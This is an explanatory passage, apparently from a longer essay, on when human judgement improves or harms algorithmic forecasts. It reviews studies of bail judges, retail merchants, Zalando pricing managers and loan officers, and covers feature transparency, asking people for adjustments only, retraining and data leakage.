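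In six experiments, *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, found that lay people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from a person. This doesn't mean that they preferred an algorithm's advice to their own judgment. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

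People may also override a model to protect their jobs. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows how this could happen even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, skilled workers 90% and unskilled workers 60%, and the workers' errors are unrelated to the model's. When an unskilled worker disagrees with the model, the model is right 73% of the time, so the worker should follow it. When a skilled worker disagrees, the worker is right 69% of the time and should override it. But if only skilled workers ever overrode the model, the boss would know from a single override that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start overriding it too. Weitzner proves that unskilled workers will override the model at least some of the time, and that the resulting forecasts can be less accurate than the model's.

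The boss in this theory learns the outcome of every forecast, so checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't remove the temptation to override. The theory doesn't show how common such overrides are, but there is some evidence that relying on a computer hurts people's reputations. Weitzner cites a study by Shaffer and colleagues (2013) in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations.

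### Showing people which features the model uses

The shop manager can't separate her private information from the rest of what she knows unless she knows what information the model uses. If the model already uses the town's events calendar, its forecast of 100 boxes accounts for the festival, and she should add nothing. If it doesn't, she should add 40. If she can't tell which is true, a compromise between the two forecasts may be the best she can think of.

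In their second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong therefore tested *feature transparency*, or showing people which features the model uses. People became better at judging when to depart from the model and by how much, and their prediction error fell by 25%. This worked even when nobody explained how the model turned the features into a forecast. That is encouraging for anyone who uses a complicated model, because listing a neural network's inputs is much easier than explaining how it works.

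However, a list of features can mislead people. If it includes a proxy for the festival, such as hotel bookings, the model may have raised its forecast already, and adding all 40 boxes would double count the festival's effect. A better display would also give the average effect of the missing fact in the training data, or at least warn people about features that are likely to be proxies for it.

The display can also be too long to be useful. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study programs that give no forecast and instead pick out a few facts about each case for a person to consider, along with anything the person already knows. They simulated this with survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. The simulated reader took each fact at face value, without accounting for why the program had chosen it. Choosing up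 to ten facts for each home reduced the reader's losses by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. Ten well-chosen facts also led to smaller losses than all 43. No people took part, so the simulation can't show how a real reader would respond. It suggests that facts which are surprising in a particular case deserve the most room on the screen, for the same reason that they deserve the largest adjustments.

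### Asking only for the adjustment

An organisation can also change what it asks people for. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, consider a company that uses people's judgement as an input to the model and doesn't let them override it. Such a company would usually ask for a full forecast, with a question like "How many boxes will we sell?" Ibrahim and colleagues propose asking instead for a *private information adjustment*, which is how much the model's forecast should change to account for information the person has and the model doesn't use.

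If the manager reasoned perfectly, asking for her full forecast would be as useful as asking only about the festival, because the model could subtract its own figure from her forecast to find the adjustment. But people are inconsistent. She might forecast 110 boxes for an ordinary week on a good day and 70 on a bad day. If the festival adds 40 boxes, her full forecast would be 150 or 110. When the model receives 110, that figure could reflect a small event worth ten boxes or a large one combined with a gloomy view of the season. Asking her only about the festival keeps her view of the season out of her answer.

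A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose private information justifies shifts that average zero and have a typical size of 20 boxes, so a model without the manager's help has a typical error of 20. (All the typical sizes here are standard deviations.) Her answer about private information contains random error, and a full forecast adds a second random error from her reading of the shared facts. If the shifts have variance $V$ and the total random error in her answer has variance $N$, the model should move its forecast by a fraction $V/(V+N)$ of the adjustment it receives or works out. The remaining average squared error is

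$$\frac{VN}{V+N}.$$

With random errors of 20 boxes on the shared facts and 10 on the private ones, the full forecast has $N=20^2+10^2=500$. The average squared error is $400\times500/900=222$, so the typical error is 14.9 boxes. The adjustment alone has $N=100$, and the typical error falls to 8.9 boxes. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of random error.

| Random error on shared facts | Random error on private facts | Typical error using her full forecast | Typical error using her adjustment |
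|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 40 | 18.3 | 17.9 |

This pattern matches Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's proof that the advantage of asking for an adjustment grows as people become less consistent about the shared facts and shrinks as they become less consistent about the private ones. The advantage disappears for someone who is perfectly consistent, even if she is consistently wrong. If the manager always underestimates ordinary weeks by 20 boxes, the model can learn from past forecasts to add the 20 back. Controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, supported these predictions.

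Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong applied the same idea to people who make the final forecast themselves. In their third experiment, they discouraged people from averaging and encouraged them to depart from the model only because of their private information. Prediction error fell by 34%. The 25% reduction from showing people the features came from a different experiment, so the nine-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much better this approach is.

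With enough past cases, feeding the manager's adjustment into a model protects against exaggeration better than letting her make the final forecast. The model can learn that her "plus 40" usually means plus 20, which would also correct for the average amount of double counting in her answers. If she makes the final forecast herself, the whole 40 goes into next week's order.

A more basic objection is that people sometimes interpret the shared facts better than the model. In the study by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, radiologists noticed signs in chest X-rays that eight leading models had missed or misused. If a hospital had asked those radiologists only what they knew besides the image, it would have lost that contribution. Asking only for private information is therefore a good rule when the model uses the shared facts at least as well as the person. Otherwise, the hospital could ask one question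 about the image and another about everything else, and learn from past cases how much weight to give each answer.

### Promotions and the pull of a good story

At many companies, a statistical program forecasts ordinary sales. When a promotion is coming, a person adds the extra sales it should bring, known as the *uplift*. The person only has to estimate this adjustment, but can still get its size wrong.

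In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal ran two experiments that imitated the software and information supply chain forecasters use. Participants saw the program's forecast of ordinary sales and the average uplift from past promotions. They also received other facts, some in numbers and some in words, of little or unknown predictive value. The sensible strategy was to stay close to the average uplift, but the extra information drew participants away from it, and they misinterpreted what they had been told.

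One such distraction is the latest promotion. Suppose promotions for similar products raise sales by 50% on average, but the most recent one for this product raised them by 80%. Bayes' rule combines the two figures according to how reliable they are. If $\mu$ is the average uplift, $\sigma^2$ is how much products' true uplifts vary around it, $y$ is the latest result and $\tau^2$ is the random variation in a single result, the best estimate is

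$$\frac{\tau^2\mu+\sigma^2y}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If products typically differ by 10 percentage points and a single result is typically off by 30, the estimate is $(900\times50+100\times80)/1000$, or 53%, so the 80% result should barely move the forecast. In practice the forecaster has seen only one result for the product, which isn't enough to tell how much such results vary, so she has no firm basis for moving further from 50%. Yet Fildes and colleagues cite evidence that companies mostly base their promotion forecasts on the latest uplift.

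Forecasters can be even more tempted to adjust for a story than for a number. Fildes and colleagues imagine a forecaster who hears that a top celebrity will front the campaign and raises the estimate from 50% to 80%. This assumes that the average from past promotions doesn't already include the effect of celebrities, but some of those promotions may have had one too. The forecaster seldom has the records to check. If she doesn't know how much difference a celebrity makes, or how often past campaigns used one, 50% remains her best estimate, even though keeping it feels like ignoring the most interesting thing she knows.

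Fildes and colleagues expected people's forecasts to be too low, although a preference for striking facts might make them too high. One reason was that people would stay too close to the program's forecast of ordinary sales. Suppose the program forecasts 100 units, and the last promotion sold 150. A forecaster who settles halfway predicts 125, an uplift of only 25%. If ordinary sales have since grown to 120, halfway is 135, and the uplift falls to 12.5%. The average uplift of 50% would give 180. So a weighted average can again miss the best forecast altogether, this time because the person treats the old promotion's sales as a target and forgets that ordinary sales have grown. The researchers also suspected that bad news about a promotion would influence people more than good news. An earlier study they cite, by de Baets and Harvey (2018), found that people typically underestimated the effects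 of promotions even after seeing several past ones.

Forecasters should start with the average uplift and write down a reason and an amount for any departure from it. A celebrity's involvement in a campaign is a reason, but without past campaigns to compare, the forecaster has no basis for choosing the amount.

### From laboratory tasks to professional work

Many experiments suggest that people seldom get the full benefit of a model's help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone, according to Guo and Spiess. This is a demanding comparison. If a person is right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that is right 80% of the time, the AI has helped a great deal, but the person would still do better to follow it every time.

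Another limit of the meta-analysis is that it covers earlier AI systems. As models get better at using their own features, people hurt the forecast more by averaging in their own reading of those features. But the shop's forecast would still need 40 more boxes for the festival, however well the model accounted for the season, unless it had the events calendar. So the newer the model, the less we can learn about the value of private information from a study of how accurate people generally were with older models.

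The percentages from the demand experiments are unlikely to carry over exactly to a hospital or a bank. A laboratory task can make it clear which facts the model lacks, while a doctor may be unable to say how much of her unease comes from the records and how much from the patient's face. She may also have years of experience with similar patients, unlike an online participant. Her mistakes can harm people, and her reputation may depend on how she uses the model. These differences could make professionals better or worse than online participants at adjusting forecasts.

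The evidence suggests that experience doesn't stop people from giving a model too little weight. In one of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The radiologists, too, were specialists doing a realistic version of their own work. But experience can improve the adjustments people make. Fildes and colleagues cite a study by Franses (2014) in which more experienced forecasters at a pharmaceutical company made more accurate adjustments. These findings are compatible, since someone can know more about the product and still give the model too little weight.

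There is less evidence that the remedies work for professionals. A list of the model's features would probably help a loan officer at least as much as it helped people online, since she has more private information to separate from what the model already uses, but this is a guess. A hospital could run a test cheaply by randomly assigning nurses to give either a full forecast or an adjustment to the model's forecast, then comparing the accuracy of the resulting forecasts once the outcomes are known.

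*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment showing that a model's exact output can matter little to experienced staff. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle at a highly selective American university, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, with 10 meaning the highest predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models using the same features and methods but slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly selected which model's score the officers saw.

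The officers didn't see how uncertain the score was or that another model disagreed with it. The experiment measured how showing the higher of an applicant's two scores, rather than the lower, affected the admission decision. Lee and colleagues call this effect *algorithmic sensitivity*. Lowering some applicants' scores on purpose would have been unethical, but the university had no reason to think either model's score was better. On average, showing the higher score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

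If the officers had averaged the score with their own view and given it much weight, a higher score should have led to more admissions. So they either gave it very little weight or used it in ways that didn't affect the final decision, such as choosing which files to read first. The university had intended the score as a rough signal of that kind, and never admitted or rejected anyone because of the score alone.

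Lee and colleagues take the result as a sign that professional judgement can offset arbitrary differences between models, which is reassuring for applicants who happened to get the lower score. But officers would have produced the same result by ignoring the score completely, even when it could have corrected a mistake. Ignoring it may have been reasonable here, because a score deserves little weight when it mostly repeats what the reader already knows. The models predicted past admissions decisions from academic records and other data in the application, and the officers could read those records themselves, along with the essays and recommendation letters that the models lacked.

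Lee and colleagues cite less reassuring work by Sele and Chugunova, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The admissions experiment can't show whether the officers had the same problem, because we have no outcome for judging which applicants the university should have admitted.

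## What overrides have done in courts, shops and lending

Courts, shops and lenders record outcomes that can show whether an override was a mistake, whereas nobody can say for certain which applicants a university should have admitted. The results from bail hearings are mostly discouraging. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that when judges in one American city overrode an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. They also found that most of the judges could have done better by choosing at random.

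### Judges and a bail algorithm

Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper reports the same main results and describes the method. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw one score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these people and detained 12% of those the algorithm would have released. By law, judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. So they couldn't justify an override by citing some other aim, as the sentencing judges in Virginia could.

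Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it. The algorithm had given the first group its highest risk score, so they would probably have done worse even if the judges had chosen well among them. This is the *selection problem*, in which overridden cases already differ from the rest because people don't override at random. Selection can also make judges look better than they were. They tended to release the people with fewer earlier arrests, so comparing those people with the average defendant marked for detention would flatter the judges' decisions.

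A fair test compares the results of people's decisions with what would have happened if the algorithm had decided the same cases. Angelova and colleagues also wanted to separate poor forecasts from a preference for leniency, so they held the release rate fixed. They compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. If the judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, both release the same people and have the same misconduct rate, however strict the judge is.

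The obstacle is selective labels, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and no one observed what they would have done if released. To fill this gap, the researchers relied on judges getting similar cases more or less at random. If one judge released every defendant with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among those she released would be the rate for the whole group below that cutoff. There generally is such a judge for the lowest cutoffs, and for the others the rate at full release can be roughly estimated from the pattern across judges. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct and those who release 90% see 13%, extending a straight line through these points gives 14% at full release. Repeating this for different cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate a judge might have.

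In the real data, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm would have released and 14.7% for all defendants. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates.

Releasing everyone would even have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, though the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants overall because more people would have been free. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges were detaining people who were safer, on average, than those they released.

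This last result depends heavily on where the line ends. The 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points. If the true rate were 15.7%, about 15% of the detained would have committed misconduct, nearly the same as among the released. For the same reason, the share of judges who did worse than random selection, estimated at 69%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. A more cautious method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then allows for the best and worst cases, still finds that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

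The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge in that group may have been right about many individual defendants, but her overrides did harm overall.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. Years of experience, politics and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Good results weren't just luck, since estimates from the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with those from the second half.

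Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's features, to test whether private information explained the difference between the groups. The two models did about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges gained from information outside the features and the others mostly added noise. However, the researchers had sorted the judges by their results, so if the models performed alike, the groups were bound to differ in whatever the models didn't capture. The persistence of good results is therefore better evidence of skill.

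Most of the information that judges had and the algorithm lacked was in a written report. It included homelessness, signs of mental illness and details of the charge. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked questions there. Compared with the better judges, the weaker ones were less willing to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, though neither fact does much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

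The clearest evidence of bias comes from the weaker judges' reactions to other people's crimes. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent offence committed while on bail, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. One defendant's crime is almost no evidence about the next defendant, and the extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct.

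In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to race and other demographics. The better judges also imposed drug and alcohol conditions 9 percentage points more often and supervision 13 percentage points more often. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, part of their advantage came from changing the outcome rather than forecasting it better. They would still have needed private information to know who needed help.

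The city's algorithm was a simple points system. When the researchers compared the judges with a machine-learning model that used the same features, the share who did worse rose to 95%. Some of the better judges may therefore have been making up for a crude formula.

### Vetoes and adjustments in the car-parts trade

Shops can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by ignoring some overrides at random. An American car-parts retailer did this in an experiment described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). Its algorithm picked out poorly selling products to remove from particular stores, and the merchants who chose the stock could veto a removal. They vetoed more than half, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the company followed the vetoes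 in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. Following them cut profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products still new to the market.

Merchants could plausibly get private information about new parts from the manufacturers that supply them. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts from the manufacturers, so they can see demand before the retailer has any sales history. Merchants said in interviews that they talked to suppliers all the time, but the experiment couldn't show which vetoes relied on those conversations. Even without such information, a sensible merchant might do better than an algorithm that has almost no data on a product.

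Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested a different kind of intervention at a car-parts chain. Merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Their adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

| | Vetoing removals (2020) | Adjusting forecasts (2025) |
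|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The final decision | The forecast behind the decision |
| Overall effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Growing products | Large gain | Large gain |
| Other products | Loss | Gain on high earners, no clear change on the rest |

The mix of products can't explain the difference. According to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, only 521 of the 17,476 products in the later experiment were growing. Adjustments raised profits most on these, but they also raised profits on established products that earned a lot, whereas vetoes had lost money on mature and declining ones. The top tenth of products by the previous year's earnings accounted for about two thirds of the total gain, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. Adjustments reduced profits on some low earners.

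Better information is a more promising explanation, and merchants in the later experiment clearly knew something useful. For growing products, their adjustments cut the average squared error of the forecasts by about 60%. Profits also rose more for products from large suppliers. The appendix goes further by asking how the adjustments reduced error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the algorithm's forecast (forecast minus actual sales) and $\eta$ the merchant's adjustment. The adjustment changes the variance of the error by

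$$\mathrm{Var}(\eta)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta).$$

The first term is always positive, because adjusting forecasts adds variation. The second is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment, the terms were 2,361 and −4,130, so the adjustments reduced the variance by about 1,769.

The same figures show that the merchants' upward and downward adjustments nearly cancelled out. A typical adjustment was about 49 units (the square root of 2,361), but the average was only 0.32, so the merchants weren't just correcting an algorithm that always forecast too high or too low. Correct adjustments to a calibrated model would also nearly cancel out. The adjustments were only slightly too large, since shrinking them all to 87% of their size ($2{,}065/2{,}361$) would have minimised the variance. But squaring the errors gives a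 few best-selling products a large influence on these numbers. The merchants may also have been correcting the algorithm's misuse of data it already had, which would reduce the variance in the same way.

Still, merchants in the earlier experiment could talk to suppliers too, so information alone probably doesn't explain why one kind of override lost money and the other made it. Whether merchants change the forecast or the final decision seems to matter more. Suppose a part must sell twice a year to be worth stocking, and the algorithm forecasts half a sale. A merchant correctly hears from a supplier that demand is about to double. If she can only veto the removal, she may keep the part because of that news. If she doubles the forecast instead, it rises to one sale a year, which is still too few, and the algorithm removes the part.

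Also, a veto can save a product but not drop one, so a merchant who is too fond of her products will make the same mistake repeatedly. Merchants who adjusted forecasts also intervened often, changing the forecasts of about four in five established products, though only by around 15% on average. The explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. The two experiments used different algorithms for different tasks, and neither randomly assigned some merchants to veto decisions and others to adjust forecasts.

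Adjusting forecasts doesn't always work this well. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and finds that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. The paper finds little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The selection problem is easier to handle with sales forecasts because the original and adjusted figures are both on record and can be compared for the same product. But a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily raise profits, as Kesavan and colleagues also found.

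### Discounts at Zalando

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range and follow its trends, can override the algorithm, but only by lowering the price and only with the same discount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company randomly blocked some of these overrides.

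The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers included only the half of the proposed overrides that looked worst. They judged this by using Zalando's own forecasts to compare the profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price. They then blocked overrides for a random selection of product groups for 15 days, without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit on these products by 237%.

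The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Managers had proposed discounts for about 7% of the product-country combinations. Blocking those discounts reduced revenue by 38% but had no clear effect on profit. Blocking the half with higher predicted quality reduced profit, while blocking the other half appeared to increase it, though not by a statistically significant amount.

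The uniform discounts probably explain some of the bad overrides. When the company blocked overrides, prices varied more between countries. A manager might have been right that a coat was going out of fashion in Germany but still have cut its price needlessly in Italy, which is as much a problem with the tool as with the manager's judgement.

The good overrides seem to reflect private information about fashion, but some may have added nothing the algorithm didn't know. They may have succeeded because managers could exceed the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum discount and a maximum price change from one week to the next. Huelden and colleagues point to these limits to explain why the algorithm hadn't chosen the managers' better prices itself, even though Zalando's forecasts could be used to identify them. Managers also sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock, and a two-week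 experiment may miss much of the benefit.

### Loan officers who talk to the borrower

A small-business lender in China gives its staff a better chance to learn something new about each case. Its AI model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, as well as the amount, interest rate and term. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the model. But for 43% of loans, the officer's changes reduced the estimated profit.

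Officers had to write down their reasons, so the researchers could look for *soft information*, meaning facts that are hard to put into a standard form. One officer wrote that the borrower's son supported the family business and might help with repayment. Others explained why a lawsuit wasn't serious or described the business's prospects. Officers added more profit when their notes included soft information. Notes about family support were associated with extra profit of 0.46% of the amount lent, and notes about the business's prospects with an extra 0.22%.

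The officers' contribution was also lower, by about 1% of the loan, when officer and borrower came from the same town, and by 0.7% when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues. Favouritism seems to have outweighed any extra knowledge officers had of borrowers from their own town. The contribution was 0.2% lower during the busiest hours of the day and 0.4% lower around public holidays, which the researchers attribute to fatigue.

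The researchers also found that officers did worse when the borrower had loans from other lenders, or when the officers asked for documents the model had already processed. They describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better. The evidence for this is less convincing than the evidence of favouritism, because borrowers with several loans are harder to judge and a worrying case may prompt an officer to ask for documents.

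In July 2024, the company began evaluating officers on defaults as well as the number of approvals. After that, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains than before, and hometown ties with smaller losses. But the measures of fatigue and algorithm aversion were associated with larger losses. The same officers apparently used the same kind of information differently when their pay depended on whether loans were repaid.

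The average gain is much less certain than these comparisons because nobody observed what the model would have earned alone. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often if they had been lent the amounts the model recommended. The officers lent 27% more on average, and under this assumption lending more will usually increase profit even if the officer has no extra information. The model had also recommended rejecting 61% of the loans in the sample, and the researchers assumed that the company would have lent that money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate.

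Mistakes in these assumptions may affect loans with and without soft information about equally, so the difference between the two groups is more credible than the average gain. But officers who have already decided to lend more may write longer notes to justify it. The data also exclude applications that the officers rejected, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping them.

Experiments in lending avoid some of these problems. Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe one by Costello and colleagues (2020), in which half the lenders got more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations on trade credit. Credit risk fell further in that half, especially for private clients without social media accounts, about whom the machine may have had less information. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises another, by Wang and colleagues (2025),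 in which people and an algorithm evaluated loans better together than either did alone. People added the most when they noticed contradictions in the algorithm's output and used them to override its mistakes, which doesn't require private information about the borrower.

### When the score itself is wrong

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County also corrected an algorithm's mistakes without needing unusual insight, because the model had received faulty family histories and the county's records showed the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers' decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they didn't do well just by ignoring its scores. The study also improves on most comparisons of accepted and overridden forecasts because a technical fault, not a worker's opinion, determined which scores were wrong. Many of the errors were mild, though,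 so the study provides less evidence about how workers would respond to a wildly wrong score.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* highlights that the workers could see the original data. Without it, they might have had the authority to override a faulty score but no way to know it was faulty. The result is a good reason to let staff check a model's inputs, but it doesn't show that they can improve a forecast when the inputs are correct.

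### Telling information from bias

Bias is easier to demonstrate than private information. If a judge becomes stricter after a stranger's crime, or a loan officer does worse at four in the afternoon, something unrelated to the case has affected the decision. To demonstrate private information, a researcher has to show that an override improved the outcome, and that the improvement didn't come from a better reading of the features the algorithm already had, a relaxed safety limit or a change in the outcome itself. None of these field studies rules out all three alternatives. The study of adjustments for car parts with growing sales comes closest, because the gains appeared where the algorithm had little data and the merchants had a known source of new information.

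Even when people have private information, they may lose more through inconsistency than they gain from it. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled the pricing habits of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer, then showed each one the prices suggested by their own model. The models didn't have the information a salesperson had just heard from a customer, but their suggestions increased profits by making prices more consistent over time.

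How often people override an algorithm reveals little about how much they know, because some decisions to follow or override it may not reflect a forecast. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can share the blame if things go wrong. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and argues that the recommendation changed what judges risk by being lenient. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they stood for re-election. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their old habits.

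Two medical studies that Angelova and colleagues review are similarly ambiguous. They concern treatment guidelines rather than forecasts for individual patients, but they raise the same question about overrides. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, weren't justified by measurable differences in how much patients benefited from treatment, though there may have been benefits nobody measured. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. This may be because they knew better, but the study doesn't show that the doctors were right.

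Randomly blocking overrides would give clearer answers, but only about the overrides that people choose to make. Overrides were common in these studies, with the judges overriding 18% of all recommendations and the car-parts merchants vetoing more than half of the removals. Meehl advised overriding a formula very seldom unless the case was as clear as a broken leg, and nobody in these studies followed this advice. Their poor average results support his warning about frequent overrides, but don't show how well people would do if they overrode only in the clearest cases.

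## Adding the information to the model

Judges and merchants who override a model this often can't be reacting each time to something as rare as a broken leg. Many of their reasons must recur, and a recurring fact can be added to the model as a feature. Retraining then estimates its effect from hundreds or thousands of past cases, far more than any nurse or merchant can remember accurately.

### What retraining does that an adjustment doesn't

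In the earlier hospital example, the model had no data on which everyday tasks patients couldn't manage alone, and it learned to forecast a stay of two days per illness. If the hospital starts recording the tasks and fits the model again, least squares finds the true coefficients, one day per illness and two per task. For a patient with six illnesses who needs help with three tasks, the old model forecasts 12 days. A nurse who adds two days per task to that forecast gets 18. The refitted model gives $6+2\times3=12$, which is right.

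The nurse could also have reached 12, but only by knowing how much of the tasks' effect the old forecast already included. Retraining estimates this from the data. It also applies the result to every patient in the same way, including those who need no help. Their forecasts should fall, but a busy nurse would probably overlook them.

For sales promotions, Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012) found that models with data on past promotions had lower errors overall than experts who adjusted a forecast by hand. A later model from the same group improved accuracy by around 30%, according to Lancaster University's *New research insights on how to best Forecast for Promotions*. The experts made unnecessarily large upward adjustments, and often failed when the evidence for a big rise in sales seemed strongest. But promotions suit retraining unusually well, because companies plan, record and repeat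 them. Even so, the 2012 study found, using a hybrid model, that the experts added something.

### Recording the fact

The hospital first has to choose when the forecast is made, such as noon on the day of discharge, and define the fact so that two nurses would record it the same way. Someone then enters what staff knew at that moment for each past case. Often nobody wrote it down. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, note that nurses and doctors may know slightly more than the system contains, for example from talking to patients. If the fact is missing from past records, the hospital has to start recording it now and wait for enough cases.

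The field for living arrangements needs three values: alone, with others and not recorded. Suppose nurses have noted only half of the patients who live alone, and the hospital fills the blanks with "with others". When a nurse later confirms that a patient like B shares a home, the model will forecast 36.4%, the risk for everyone without a note, instead of 20%. The false zeros in Allegheny County did the same kind of harm.

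The analyst then fits the model on older cases and tests it on newer ones. Albu and colleagues advise separating the two sets before preparing the data, so that nothing from the test cases influences the training. The analyst also needs to refit the old model on the same older cases, without the new feature, because otherwise an improvement might come from the fresher data. The new feature is worth keeping if it reduces errors on the test cases. If it doesn't, the forecast may already have reflected the fact, or there may be too few cases to tell.

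### Facts that arrive too late

Training data can contain information that nobody will have when the forecast is due, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose a hospital discharges 50 patients who live alone, and 20 of them later return. At discharge, nurses note "lives alone" for only 25 of the 50, ten of whom return. Staff fill in missing details whenever a patient comes back, which adds the note to the records of the other ten who return. Now 20 of the 35 patients with the note have returned, so the model learns that the note means a 57% risk. But the next patient who has the note at discharge will have a risk of only 40%. Testing on unseen cases won't reveal the mistake if staff completed those records in the same way.

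Leakage can make a useless model look excellent. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three models to predict whether patients would die in hospital, using only the diagnostic codes that hospitals finalise for billing after a patient has left. All three had an AUC of about 0.97 on unseen cases, higher than published models with many more features. Cardiac arrest, brain death and a meeting about palliative care were among the strongest predictors. So was a superficial eye injury, which could be a sign of low risk because doctors may record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable.

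The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that built prediction models from the same hospital database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event during a hospital stay, 37 used diagnostic codes from that stay, although the documentation for both databases warns against it. They didn't measure how much this inflated each result. They recommend choosing the forecast time in advance and using only information that was already in the system by then. The date of an event isn't enough to establish this, because staff may record the event days later.

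Reasons for overrides are especially prone to leakage. A loan officer who writes "the business looked shaky" after a borrower defaults may believe she thought so at the time. If she writes such notes only about borrowers who default, the model will treat them as a nearly perfect predictor.

### How many cases it takes

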